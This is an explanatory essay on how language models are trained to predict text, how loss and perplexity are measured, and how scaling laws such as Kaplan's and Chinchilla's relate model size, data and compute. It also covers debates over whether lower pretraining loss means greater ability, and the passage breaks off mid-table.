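# Scale, generalisation and levels of analysis: what language models learn and how to explain it

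## What language models are trained to do and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. The large models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which perform long sequences of simple arithmetic using billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers mainly by having the network predict text repeatedly while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make its predictions more accurate. Models first trained this way now translate, write computer programs and solve problems from mathematics olympiads.

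Nobody disputes that language models are trained to predict text, but researchers disagree about what follows from this. They disagree about whether a larger model can do things that a smaller one cannot, or only does the same things better. They also disagree about whether predicting text is enough to produce abilities that extend beyond the training text. Finally, a model's behaviour can be described at several levels, from the problem it solves down to the individual multiplications, and researchers differ over which of these descriptions explains what the model does.

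### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process text, a separate program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or pieces of words. The pieces need not mean anything. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness".

Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the opening "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, picture a model that gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

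p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model's parameters, or weights, are adjustable numbers that start out random. In training, the model predicts the next token of a real document, a formula scores the prediction against the token that came next, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can train on a large part of the web.

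### Loss and perplexity

The score, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss for a whole text is the average over all its tokens. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that, with logarithms to base 2, a token's loss is the fewest bits needed to encode it so that anyone with the same model could recover it. Many researchers instead use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats.

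Suppose a model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, and the true token after that a probability of 0.25.

| Probability of the true token | Loss in bits | Loss in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.39 | 4 |
| Both tokens together | 1.5 | 1.04 | 2.83 |

Halving the probability a model gives to the correct token adds one bit to its loss on that token. Perplexity converts the average loss into a number of equally likely options, and equals 2 raised to the loss in bits or *e* raised to the loss in nats. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/4 in another has an average loss of 1.5 bits. Its perplexity is 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83, not the average of 2 and 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss,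 so "log-perplexity", "cross-entropy" and "loss" all name the same quantity. Two published loss figures are comparable only if they use the same unit and test text. The same loss is a number about 30 percent lower in nats than in bits, and some benchmarks average over words or characters instead of tokens.

### Pretraining, post-training and prompts

Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses a huge body of text and produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation is not always what the user had in mind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3, given the first sentence of a news article, often continued it as if it were a tweet, adding replies.

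Developers deal with this mostly by post-training. They train the base model further on examples of instructions and good responses, or they use reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs that people rate highly or that solve a problem correctly. How much ability this adds is disputed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

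The other remedy is few-shot prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt contains some worked examples, followed by a new case for the model to complete. When Brown and colleagues put three earlier news articles before the new headline, GPT-3 reliably wrote news. Their few-shot prompts typically contained between 10 and 100 examples. A one-shot prompt contains a single example, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction.

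In-context learning is the improvement that examples or instructions in the prompt bring without any change to the model's weights. The improvement can be large. On a task of deleting stray characters from inside words, GPT-3 scored 8 percent with only an instruction, 45 percent with one example and about 67 percent with many. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that critics had long cited the failure of older systems to learn from a few examples as evidence that human learning depends on something other than pattern recognition. GPT-3's result was therefore relevant to that dispute.

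It is less clear whether "learning" is the right word. Jurafsky and Martin point out that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance, which suggests that the examples mainly convey what the task is and what form the answer should take. Brown and colleagues leave the question open, describing a spectrum from recognising a task seen in training to learning a skill from scratch. They expect translation to be near the first end and unscrambling words near the second.

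### Three things that "generalisation" can mean

Much of the argument arises because people shift between different senses of "generalisation". All of them refer to correct performance on cases that differ from the training data, but they vary greatly in how different those cases must be.

The mildest form of generalisation is to new text of the same kind. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), held back part of the web text they had collected for GPT-2. The model's loss was similar on the training text and the held-back text, and both losses fell together as the models grew. A model that had merely stored its training text would have done much better on that text than on the held-back text.

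Generalisation to new tasks is more surprising. When Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles, GPT-2 produced something like a summary, and its score dropped by 6.4 points without the cue. Such tasks are new only in the sense that nobody had trained the model for them, and the training data may contain many examples of them. Radford and colleagues reproduce sentences from their training set in which a writer quotes some French and then translates it. About 10 megabytes of French remained in the set even though they had tried to filter out pages in other languages.

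Generalisation to cases unlike anything in training is hard to establish because it requires knowing what the training data contain. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found 17. For subtraction they found 2. GPT-3 got about 80 percent of the additions right, so it cannot have looked up more than a small fraction of the answers. But it had not necessarily learned to add. Its accuracy was around 25 percent with four digits and under 10 percent with five, and a person who has mastered the school method does not lose accuracy that sharply with longer numbers.

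### How GPT-2 and GPT-3 started the argument

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter network trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to do the tasks that people demonstrate in writing, because doing so helps to predict the writing. Their evidence was mixed. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems at answering questions about a passage, and those systems had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But its summaries barely outscored three sentences taken at random from the article, and it correctly answered only 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions. Radford and colleagues called this performance far from usable.

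The obvious next step was to make the model bigger, but not everyone thought this was worthwhile. Brown and colleagues quote critics who noted that doubling a model's size had raised its score by only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, and who concluded that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 then gained 8 points on the same test with no examples in the prompt, and 18 with examples.

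Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens. Loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly with size, close to the trend that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had fitted to smaller models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Some abilities improved abruptly instead. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic less than a tenth of the time. The largest was almost perfect at two digits and usually right at three. The dispute about size has largely been about how to interpret such jumps in ability when prediction error falls steadily.

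The GPT-3 paper contains both sides of the dispute about prediction. It reports many tasks that the model performed without any training for them, but it also predicts that the method will reach a limit. Brown and colleagues objected that the training objective treats every token as equally important, trains the model to predict whereas useful systems need to act towards goals, and gives it no contact with the physical world. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

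In arithmetic, GPT-3 often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, and Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than consulting a stored table. Their evidence for this claim about the model's internal procedure was a list of wrong answers. Other writers reason from the training objective that a system built to continue text can only be stringing words together by their statistics. Keller and Eisenmann think this is a plain mistake, since evolution "aims" only at survival and reproduction and has still produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Their analogy shows that a simple objective can produce complicated machinery, but finding out whether it has done so in a given model requires examining its internals. The two sides disagree partly because they are describing the system at different levels, a distinction that the neuroscientist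 David Marr drew for the study of vision.

### The scaling hypothesis and whether it could fail

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) offered a bold interpretation of GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis is roughly that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. This rests on what Branwen calls the pretraining thesis, which is that human writing depends on logic, causes and people's motives, so a model that has learned all the easy regularities can lower its loss further only by capturing those as well.

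Branwen worried that learning the subtle signals might take more text than exists, and that models might keep absorbing facts without getting any better at reasoning. GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that these worries were mostly wrong. But Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where GPT-3's abilities would appear, or who could say what the next 30 percent reduction in loss would bring.

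Two philosophers turned that admission into an objection. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. The weak version holds that loss on unseen text falls along a particular kind of curve, a power law, as computing power grows. The strong version holds that new cognitive abilities appear, unexpectedly, as the loss falls. (Branwen also speaks of a "weak scaling hypothesis", but means something else by it: the view, attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must first invent the right algorithms piece by piece and can then enlarge each one.)

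The weak version would fail if the curve flattened, but this is a real test only if someone fixes the curve in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin give a range of slopes, but by the formula Branwen uses, GPT-3's loss fell more slowly with computing power than that range allows. The curve's shape has therefore held up, although its slope has already fallen outside their range.

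Loss has continued to fall. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 and found that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The figures are given by release date, not computing power, so they show continued progress but do not test the power law.

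The strong version of the hypothesis is harder to defend because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. If larger models gain a new skill, that counts as support, but if they don't, proponents can say the skill will appear later. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin add that nobody has good measures of these abilities. People's scores on different intelligence tests correlate well enough to suggest that the tests measure something in common, but no one has shown this for language models given the same tests.

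This seems right about the hypothesis as people usually state it, but the fault can be fixed. Branwen, for example, suggested that models with 10 trillion parameters would master WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, and that forecast could turn out false. It extends a trend on an existing test, though. The strong version concerns abilities that no current model shows at all, which are much harder to name in advance.

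### Three claims that often travel together

"Scaling works" can mean that larger models predict text better, that they can do new things, or that prediction alone is enough for general ability. The evidence for the first claim is very good and tends to make the other two seem more credible, but each needs its own evidence.

A model could predict text better by becoming slightly more accurate about names, spelling and stock phrases, without gaining any new ability. It could also gain new abilities with size but still need something besides prediction to become generally capable, as Brown and colleagues expected in 2020. The word "larger" is also ambiguous. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but it also trained on more data and used far more computing power, so comparing the two does not show which of these increases improved its performance.

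In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, measuring how fast scores on a broad index of abilities rose among models whose base versions predicted text equally well. If ability depended only on prediction, these scores would not have risen. They rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models. At least among open models, the result makes it difficult to attribute all of the recent progress to pretraining loss. Those who think ability depends only on prediction can still reply that the later stages of training may only bring out abilities the base model already had, which is close to Pachocki's view of post-training.

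## How size, data and computing power reduce prediction error

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters, its training data or the computing power used. Researchers fit one by training many fairly small models and drawing a curve through their losses. Developers then use the curve to plan a large training run, which they can usually afford only once. The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

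L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants, chosen to make the formula fit the measured losses as closely as possible.

### What each term means

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. For example, many names could follow "My sister is called", and no amount of training can reveal which one the writer had in mind. Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, meaning how unpredictable the text itself is.

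A/N^a is the error added by limited size, because a network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. B/D^b is the error added by limited training, because the network has seen only a sample of text and its parameters have been adjusted only a limited number of times. Both terms are power laws, so every tenfold increase in N divides the first by 10^a, and every tenfold increase in D divides the second by 10^b, whatever the starting value.

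The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with loss in nats per token. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Multiplying the parameters by ten divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and leaves the other two terms alone.

| Parameters | Tokens | Computing power | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
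| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 6.94 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 1.891 | 6.63 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 10 | 1.859 | 6.42 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 6.13 |

Using ten times as many parameters takes ten times the computing power and lowers the loss by 0.045 nats, or about 2 percent. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would have a loss of 1.853 nats. The percentage makes the gain look smaller than it is, because the total loss includes a floor that no model can get below. The first model's loss is 0.247 nats above that floor, and the larger model removes 18 percent of this gap.

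### How to divide a budget between size and data

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as fundamentally about how to divide computing power between parameters and data. Computing power, written C, means the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and training needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens.

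In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. On their figures, a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and MT-NLG, with 530 billion, were both much larger than GPT-3 but were trained on about as much text, roughly 300 billion tokens.

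Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and training tokens should instead grow equally, by about 3.2 times each when the computing budget grows tenfold. They reached this conclusion by three methods. In one, they trained models of several sizes with the same computing budget and plotted the final losses. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between. They repeated this for nine budgets to find how the best size grows with the budget.

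The formula gives a similar answer. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative to zero gives aA/N^a = bB/D^b, so the best N grows as C to the power b/(a + b). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that a and b are roughly equal in practice. The power is then about one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with the budget. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

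Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training Chinchilla with about the same computing power as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large test collection. The comparison used only one training run of each model, and Chinchilla also used a better algorithm for adjusting its parameters, so the new balance between model size and data may not explain its whole lead.

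*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers often train small models far beyond this ratio because small models are cheaper to run.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the adjustments were still large and the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end at that point. Short training runs therefore looked worse than they were, which made extra size look like the better use of computing power.

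Porian, Wortsman and colleagues later reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They found three causes for its difference from Hoffmann's law: the computation used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up period at the start of training, and the need to tune the training algorithm separately for each size of model. After they corrected for these, the two laws agreed very closely, which is evidence against the learning-rate explanation.

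*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without it. The table is a small share of a large model's parameters but most of a tiny model's. One of Kaplan's small models, with two layers of width 128, had about 0.4 million parameters by the team's count and another 6.4 million in the table. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion, and another 80 million in the table. Between the two models, Kaplan's count grows 3,750-fold but the full count grows only about 230-fold. The best model size therefore appears to rise much faster with the computing budget when measured Kaplan's way. Simulating Hoffmann's study with Kaplan's counting and small models produced exponents close to Kaplan's.

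These two explanations overlap, since the last layer and the embedding table both depend on the size of the vocabulary and both matter most in small models. The trend that Kaplan's team found fit the models they trained, but it became inaccurate when extended to models hundreds of times larger, where the parts they had left out no longer mattered.

### How a good fit can mislead

Hoffmann's formula had a fault of its own. For Gopher's budget it recommended about 40 billion parameters, while another of the team's three methods recommended 67 billion. DeepMind never released the raw results, so, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts, outside researchers transcribed them from the published charts. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* then refitted the formula:

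L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The accompanying paper, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), shows that the original constants conflict with the other two methods. Comparing them with the new constants shows that two fits can predict nearly the same gain from the next increase in scale but very different amounts of remaining improvement. With the new constants, the loss for 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens is 1.974 nats, and ten times the parameters lowers it to 1.929. This gain of 0.045 nats is the same as with the original constants. But the floor is 0.127 nats higher, a rise almost three times that gain, and the loss that more scale could still remove has fallen from 0.247 nats to 0.157.

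The main long-run difference between Kaplan's law and Hoffmann's is that only Hoffmann's has a floor. Kaplan's basic formula for size is a pure power law, L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076, so each doubling of the parameters (N) cuts the whole loss (L) by about 5 percent. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not keep falling to zero, but they saw no flattening in their data. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* points out that the two laws behave alike over a certain range and then diverge because of the floor.

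Rounding is another source of error. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues rounded their published constants enough to bias predictions significantly. The exponents apply to numbers in the billions and trillions, so changing the data exponent by only 0.005 changes the data penalty at 1.4 trillion tokens by about 15 percent. The paper also found that models trained for extremely long periods kept improving, but more slowly than the formula predicts, and that no single curve fitted both its smallest and its larger models well.

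A more hidden problem arises when researchers train every model at the recommended ratio. Suppose D is always 20N and the two exponents are equal. The formula then reduces to

L = E + (A + B/20^a)/N^a

The measured losses can determine the sum in brackets, but not A and B separately. Any values of A and B that give the same sum fit these runs equally well, but they give different predictions for a model with a different balance of size and data. A researcher has to vary N and D independently to find out what each contributes.

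Estimates of the best model size also vary with the training text and the fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for the computing power used to train Gopher, Hoffmann's methods give 40 billion parameters with one dataset and fitting method, and 73 billion with another. Readers often cannot check such choices, since *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most omit details needed to reproduce the fit.

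### What happens when the text runs out

Hoffmann's law assumes that nearly every training token is new. Once developers have used all their suitable text, they can train the model on it again, but a second pass improves its predictions less than new text would. Repetition also makes overfitting more likely, in which a model adapts to the particular passages it was trained on and predicts other text worse.

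*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* examined training sets in which part of the text is repeated. Repeating a moderately sized part many times harmed models more than repeating a large part a few times or a small part very many times, so the harm does not simply grow with the number of repeats.

If the amount of text is fixed, Hoffmann's ratio also fixes the size of the model, so extra computing power is of no use. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, argue that the best size keeps growing with computing power. Their law adds a penalty for overfitting that is zero on the first pass through the text and then rises with the number of passes and the size of the model. It also subtracts a term for ensembling, which means training several models and combining their predictions. To keep very large models from overfitting,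 they use much stronger weight decay, which keeps the parameters close to zero during training.

For 5 trillion tokens, the 20-to-1 rule gives a maximum of 250 billion parameters. With a budget of 10²⁹ operations, the new law gives about 7,000 times as many, counted across the whole ensemble. That budget is about 170,000 times Chinchilla's, so the parameter count relies on a very long extrapolation of the kind that misled Kaplan's readers. The more secure result is that loss on a fixed body of text kept falling with computing power when the researchers scaled the training settings too, while earlier recipes made the loss worse.

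### Why the penalties might follow power laws

None of this explains why loss follows a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason unclear. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes a common suggestion, that the loss inherits power laws already present in the data. A familiar example is Zipf's law, by which the second most common word in a large body of text appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on.

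Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that something similar holds for skills. They assume that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, and that a model learns the most frequently useful ones first. It would learn to close brackets, for example, long before it learned the conventions of medieval land deeds. They also assume that the skill ranked k matters for a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and that learning a skill lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. The extra loss from all the skills a model has not learned, after learning the first n, is then proportional to 1/n^a. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and this extra loss is the A/N^a term in Hoffmann's law. A model may learn a single skill abruptly, but its average loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills.

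The same assumptions also predict the data exponent. If a model must see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, D tokens are enough for a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), so the exponent should be a/(1+a). With Hoffmann's a of 0.34 this gives 0.25, fairly close to the fitted 0.28. With Epoch AI's refit it gives 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. The simplest version of the theory therefore matches the older constants better than the corrected ones. Letting skills differ in how much model capacity or how many training examples they need might improve the fit, but each such allowance makes the theory harder to test.

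In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu starts with how a model represents each token internally, as a list of numbers whose length is called the width. The model has to represent far more features of the text than there are numbers in the list, so it stores them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, and the features interfere with one another. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Liu finds that part of the loss is also inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the width halves that part.

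The number of parameters, N, is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width, m. If designers increase depth and width together, N grows as the cube of the width, so a penalty of 1/m falls as 1/N^(1/3). This exponent of 1/3 is surprisingly close to the measured exponents for size, which are 0.34 and 0.35 in the two fits of Hoffmann's law. The agreement does not rule out the skills account, which can match any exponent with a suitable choice of frequencies. Both accounts could also be partly right, since crowding might affect rare skills most.

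A stronger test is to predict an exponent before measuring it. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) does this for the data penalty, using two measurements of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. A rough argument for why these could be enough is that weak, long-distance correlations stand out from chance only in a large sample, so more data lets a model use context from further back. The second measurement then shows how much that extra context improves prediction.

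Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and its predictions closely matched the results of models trained from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The formula covers only the data penalty, and both datasets are small by current standards. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also traces the law to the statistics of language, using explicit assumptions about how vocabulary and information grow with text length. If explanations of this kind are right, what remains to be explained is mostly why language has these statistics.

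### Methods that pay off only with more computing power

The constants in a scaling law describe one way of building and training models, and a better method changes them. If a method lowers A, developers can reach the same size penalty with a fixed fraction of the parameters, such as half, at any model size. Raising the exponent a saves a larger fraction of the parameters as models grow, but may help small models very little.

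Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that many improvements are of the second kind, with small or even negative benefits at low budgets. The switch from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's is one example. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this switch reduces the computing power needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for those on the scale of PaLM (540 billion parameters). The estimate comes from comparing the two fitted formulas, so any errors in them affect it.

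This complicates any comparison between an old small model and a new large one. The large model usually also uses better methods, some of which work well only in large models. Davidson suggests separating the effects by training a model with the new methods on the old computing budget, then working out how much computing power the old methods would have needed to match it. Without such a run, a chart of successive flagship models makes gains that came partly from better methods look like the effect of size alone. Small experiments can also make a method look useless when it would have helped a larger model.

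### What the law leaves out

Hoffmann's formula predicts only the average loss. It has no term for translation, arithmetic or any other task, and two models with the same loss can make different mistakes. *Universal scaling law* (2026) extends this kind of fit to the whole course of training and to evaluation scores, but researchers have to measure those scores before fitting them.

Chinchilla's loss should be about 0.06 nats lower than Gopher's, according to Hoffmann's constants. Chinchilla averaged 67.6 percent on exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. It scored higher than Gopher in 51 subjects and the same in two. Despite its lower predicted loss, it scored worse in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and a test of moral judgement.

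## Whether lower prediction error means greater ability

Chinchilla's lower predicted loss came with better exam scores in most subjects, but not all. For years nobody outside the leading companies could check whether ability rises as loss falls across several generations of models, because the companies kept their loss figures private. OpenAI released its figures on 22 November 2026, in the post where Pachocki argues that loss and ability are closely linked.

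### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measured its models' losses on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

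Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the chart uses natural logarithms, so the losses are in nats. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the average probability of the correct token.

| Model | Loss in nats | Average probability of the correct token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37.2% | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40.3% | 2.48 |
| Model with the results in mathematics | 0.76 | 46.8% | 2.14 |
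| Range where Pachocki expects further changes | 0.68–0.70 | 49.7–50.7% | 1.97–2.01 |

The averages are geometric means, so a few tokens to which the model gave very low probability pull them down a long way. The model predicts many tokens in code, such as closing brackets, with near certainty, which is why the figures look so much better than the 1.94 nats that Hoffmann's formula gives for Chinchilla on ordinary text.

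The rise from 37 to 47 percent over four years is larger than it looks because it compounds over a passage. The later model gives the average token a probability 1.26 times as high, so over 100 tokens, about the length of a short function, it makes the correct text roughly ten billion times as probable. That ratio doesn't measure how much better the model is at any task, and it can't by itself show which abilities came with the gain.

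Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes two reasons to be careful with the chart. OpenAI admits that the held-out sample is small, and the chart may not correct for the new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokeniser cuts the same code into 90 tokens instead of 100, a total loss of 91 nats becomes 1.01 per token instead of 0.91, even though the model predicts the code equally well. Without a correction, this would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and its successors.

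### The argument from compression

Pachocki's argument starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression, which means that a model with a lower loss can compress the same text into a smaller file. By OpenAI's figures, a million tokens of the company's code would take about 1.43 million bits with GPT-3.5 and 1.10 million with the model whose loss is 0.76, or 23 percent fewer.

The rest of the argument resembles Branwen's pretraining thesis. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, which in code are syntax and repeated names, it can compress the code further only by capturing what the program is for and how its parts fit together. Pachocki thinks later training mostly harnesses this learned structure, so on this view progress in training compressors is the main thing to follow. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds the practical advantage that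 loss has remained a usable measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Lower loss could mean greater ability in three senses, each requiring different evidence. Loss tracks average ability if models with lower loss usually score higher overall. It forecasts performance on a given task only if researchers can predict the score at a loss no model has yet reached. To show that lower loss causes greater ability, they would have to lower the loss, hold everything else equal and find that the model could do more. Pachocki's chart mostly concerns average ability, and even there the evidence is mixed.

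### The sudden fall in 2026

Cotra and Denain, of the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 nats a year after it. The average probability of the correct token therefore grew by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, so the change of pace is much better established than its size.

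The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 came another five or six months later, which gw thinks is enough time for a few overlapping training runs, each larger than the last. On this account, the company solved some practical problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it.

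Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published on 4 December, gives this account some support. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That is what one would expect if the long stall was specific to OpenAI. But if Anthropic sped up too, catching up can't fully explain the speed-up.

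Better methods are one possible explanation for the rest. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. That limit is about 170 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a company has been making its models larger.

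The choice of test might also explain part of the fall. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artefact, because recent models train on more code and OpenAI measured the loss on code. Adding code to the training mix would lower this loss without necessarily improving the model's predictions of anything else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape but accepts that it could.

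OpenAI has not published the data needed to choose between these explanations. Raschka asks for the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Losses on several other kinds of text would show how much of the improvement is specific to code.

Knowing the lowest achievable loss, or floor, would also help in interpreting an improvement. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list the unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki concedes. The same fall in loss, from 0.90 to 0.76, would remove 35 percent of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.50, but 70 percent if it were 0.70.

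### Ability that rose while loss stood still

Anthropic published its curve along with a reply to Pachocki from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The objection is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, and much of recent models' capability comes from that later stage.

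The evidence combines OpenAI's losses with the scores Faisal gives for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index, which puts models on a single scale using their results on many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
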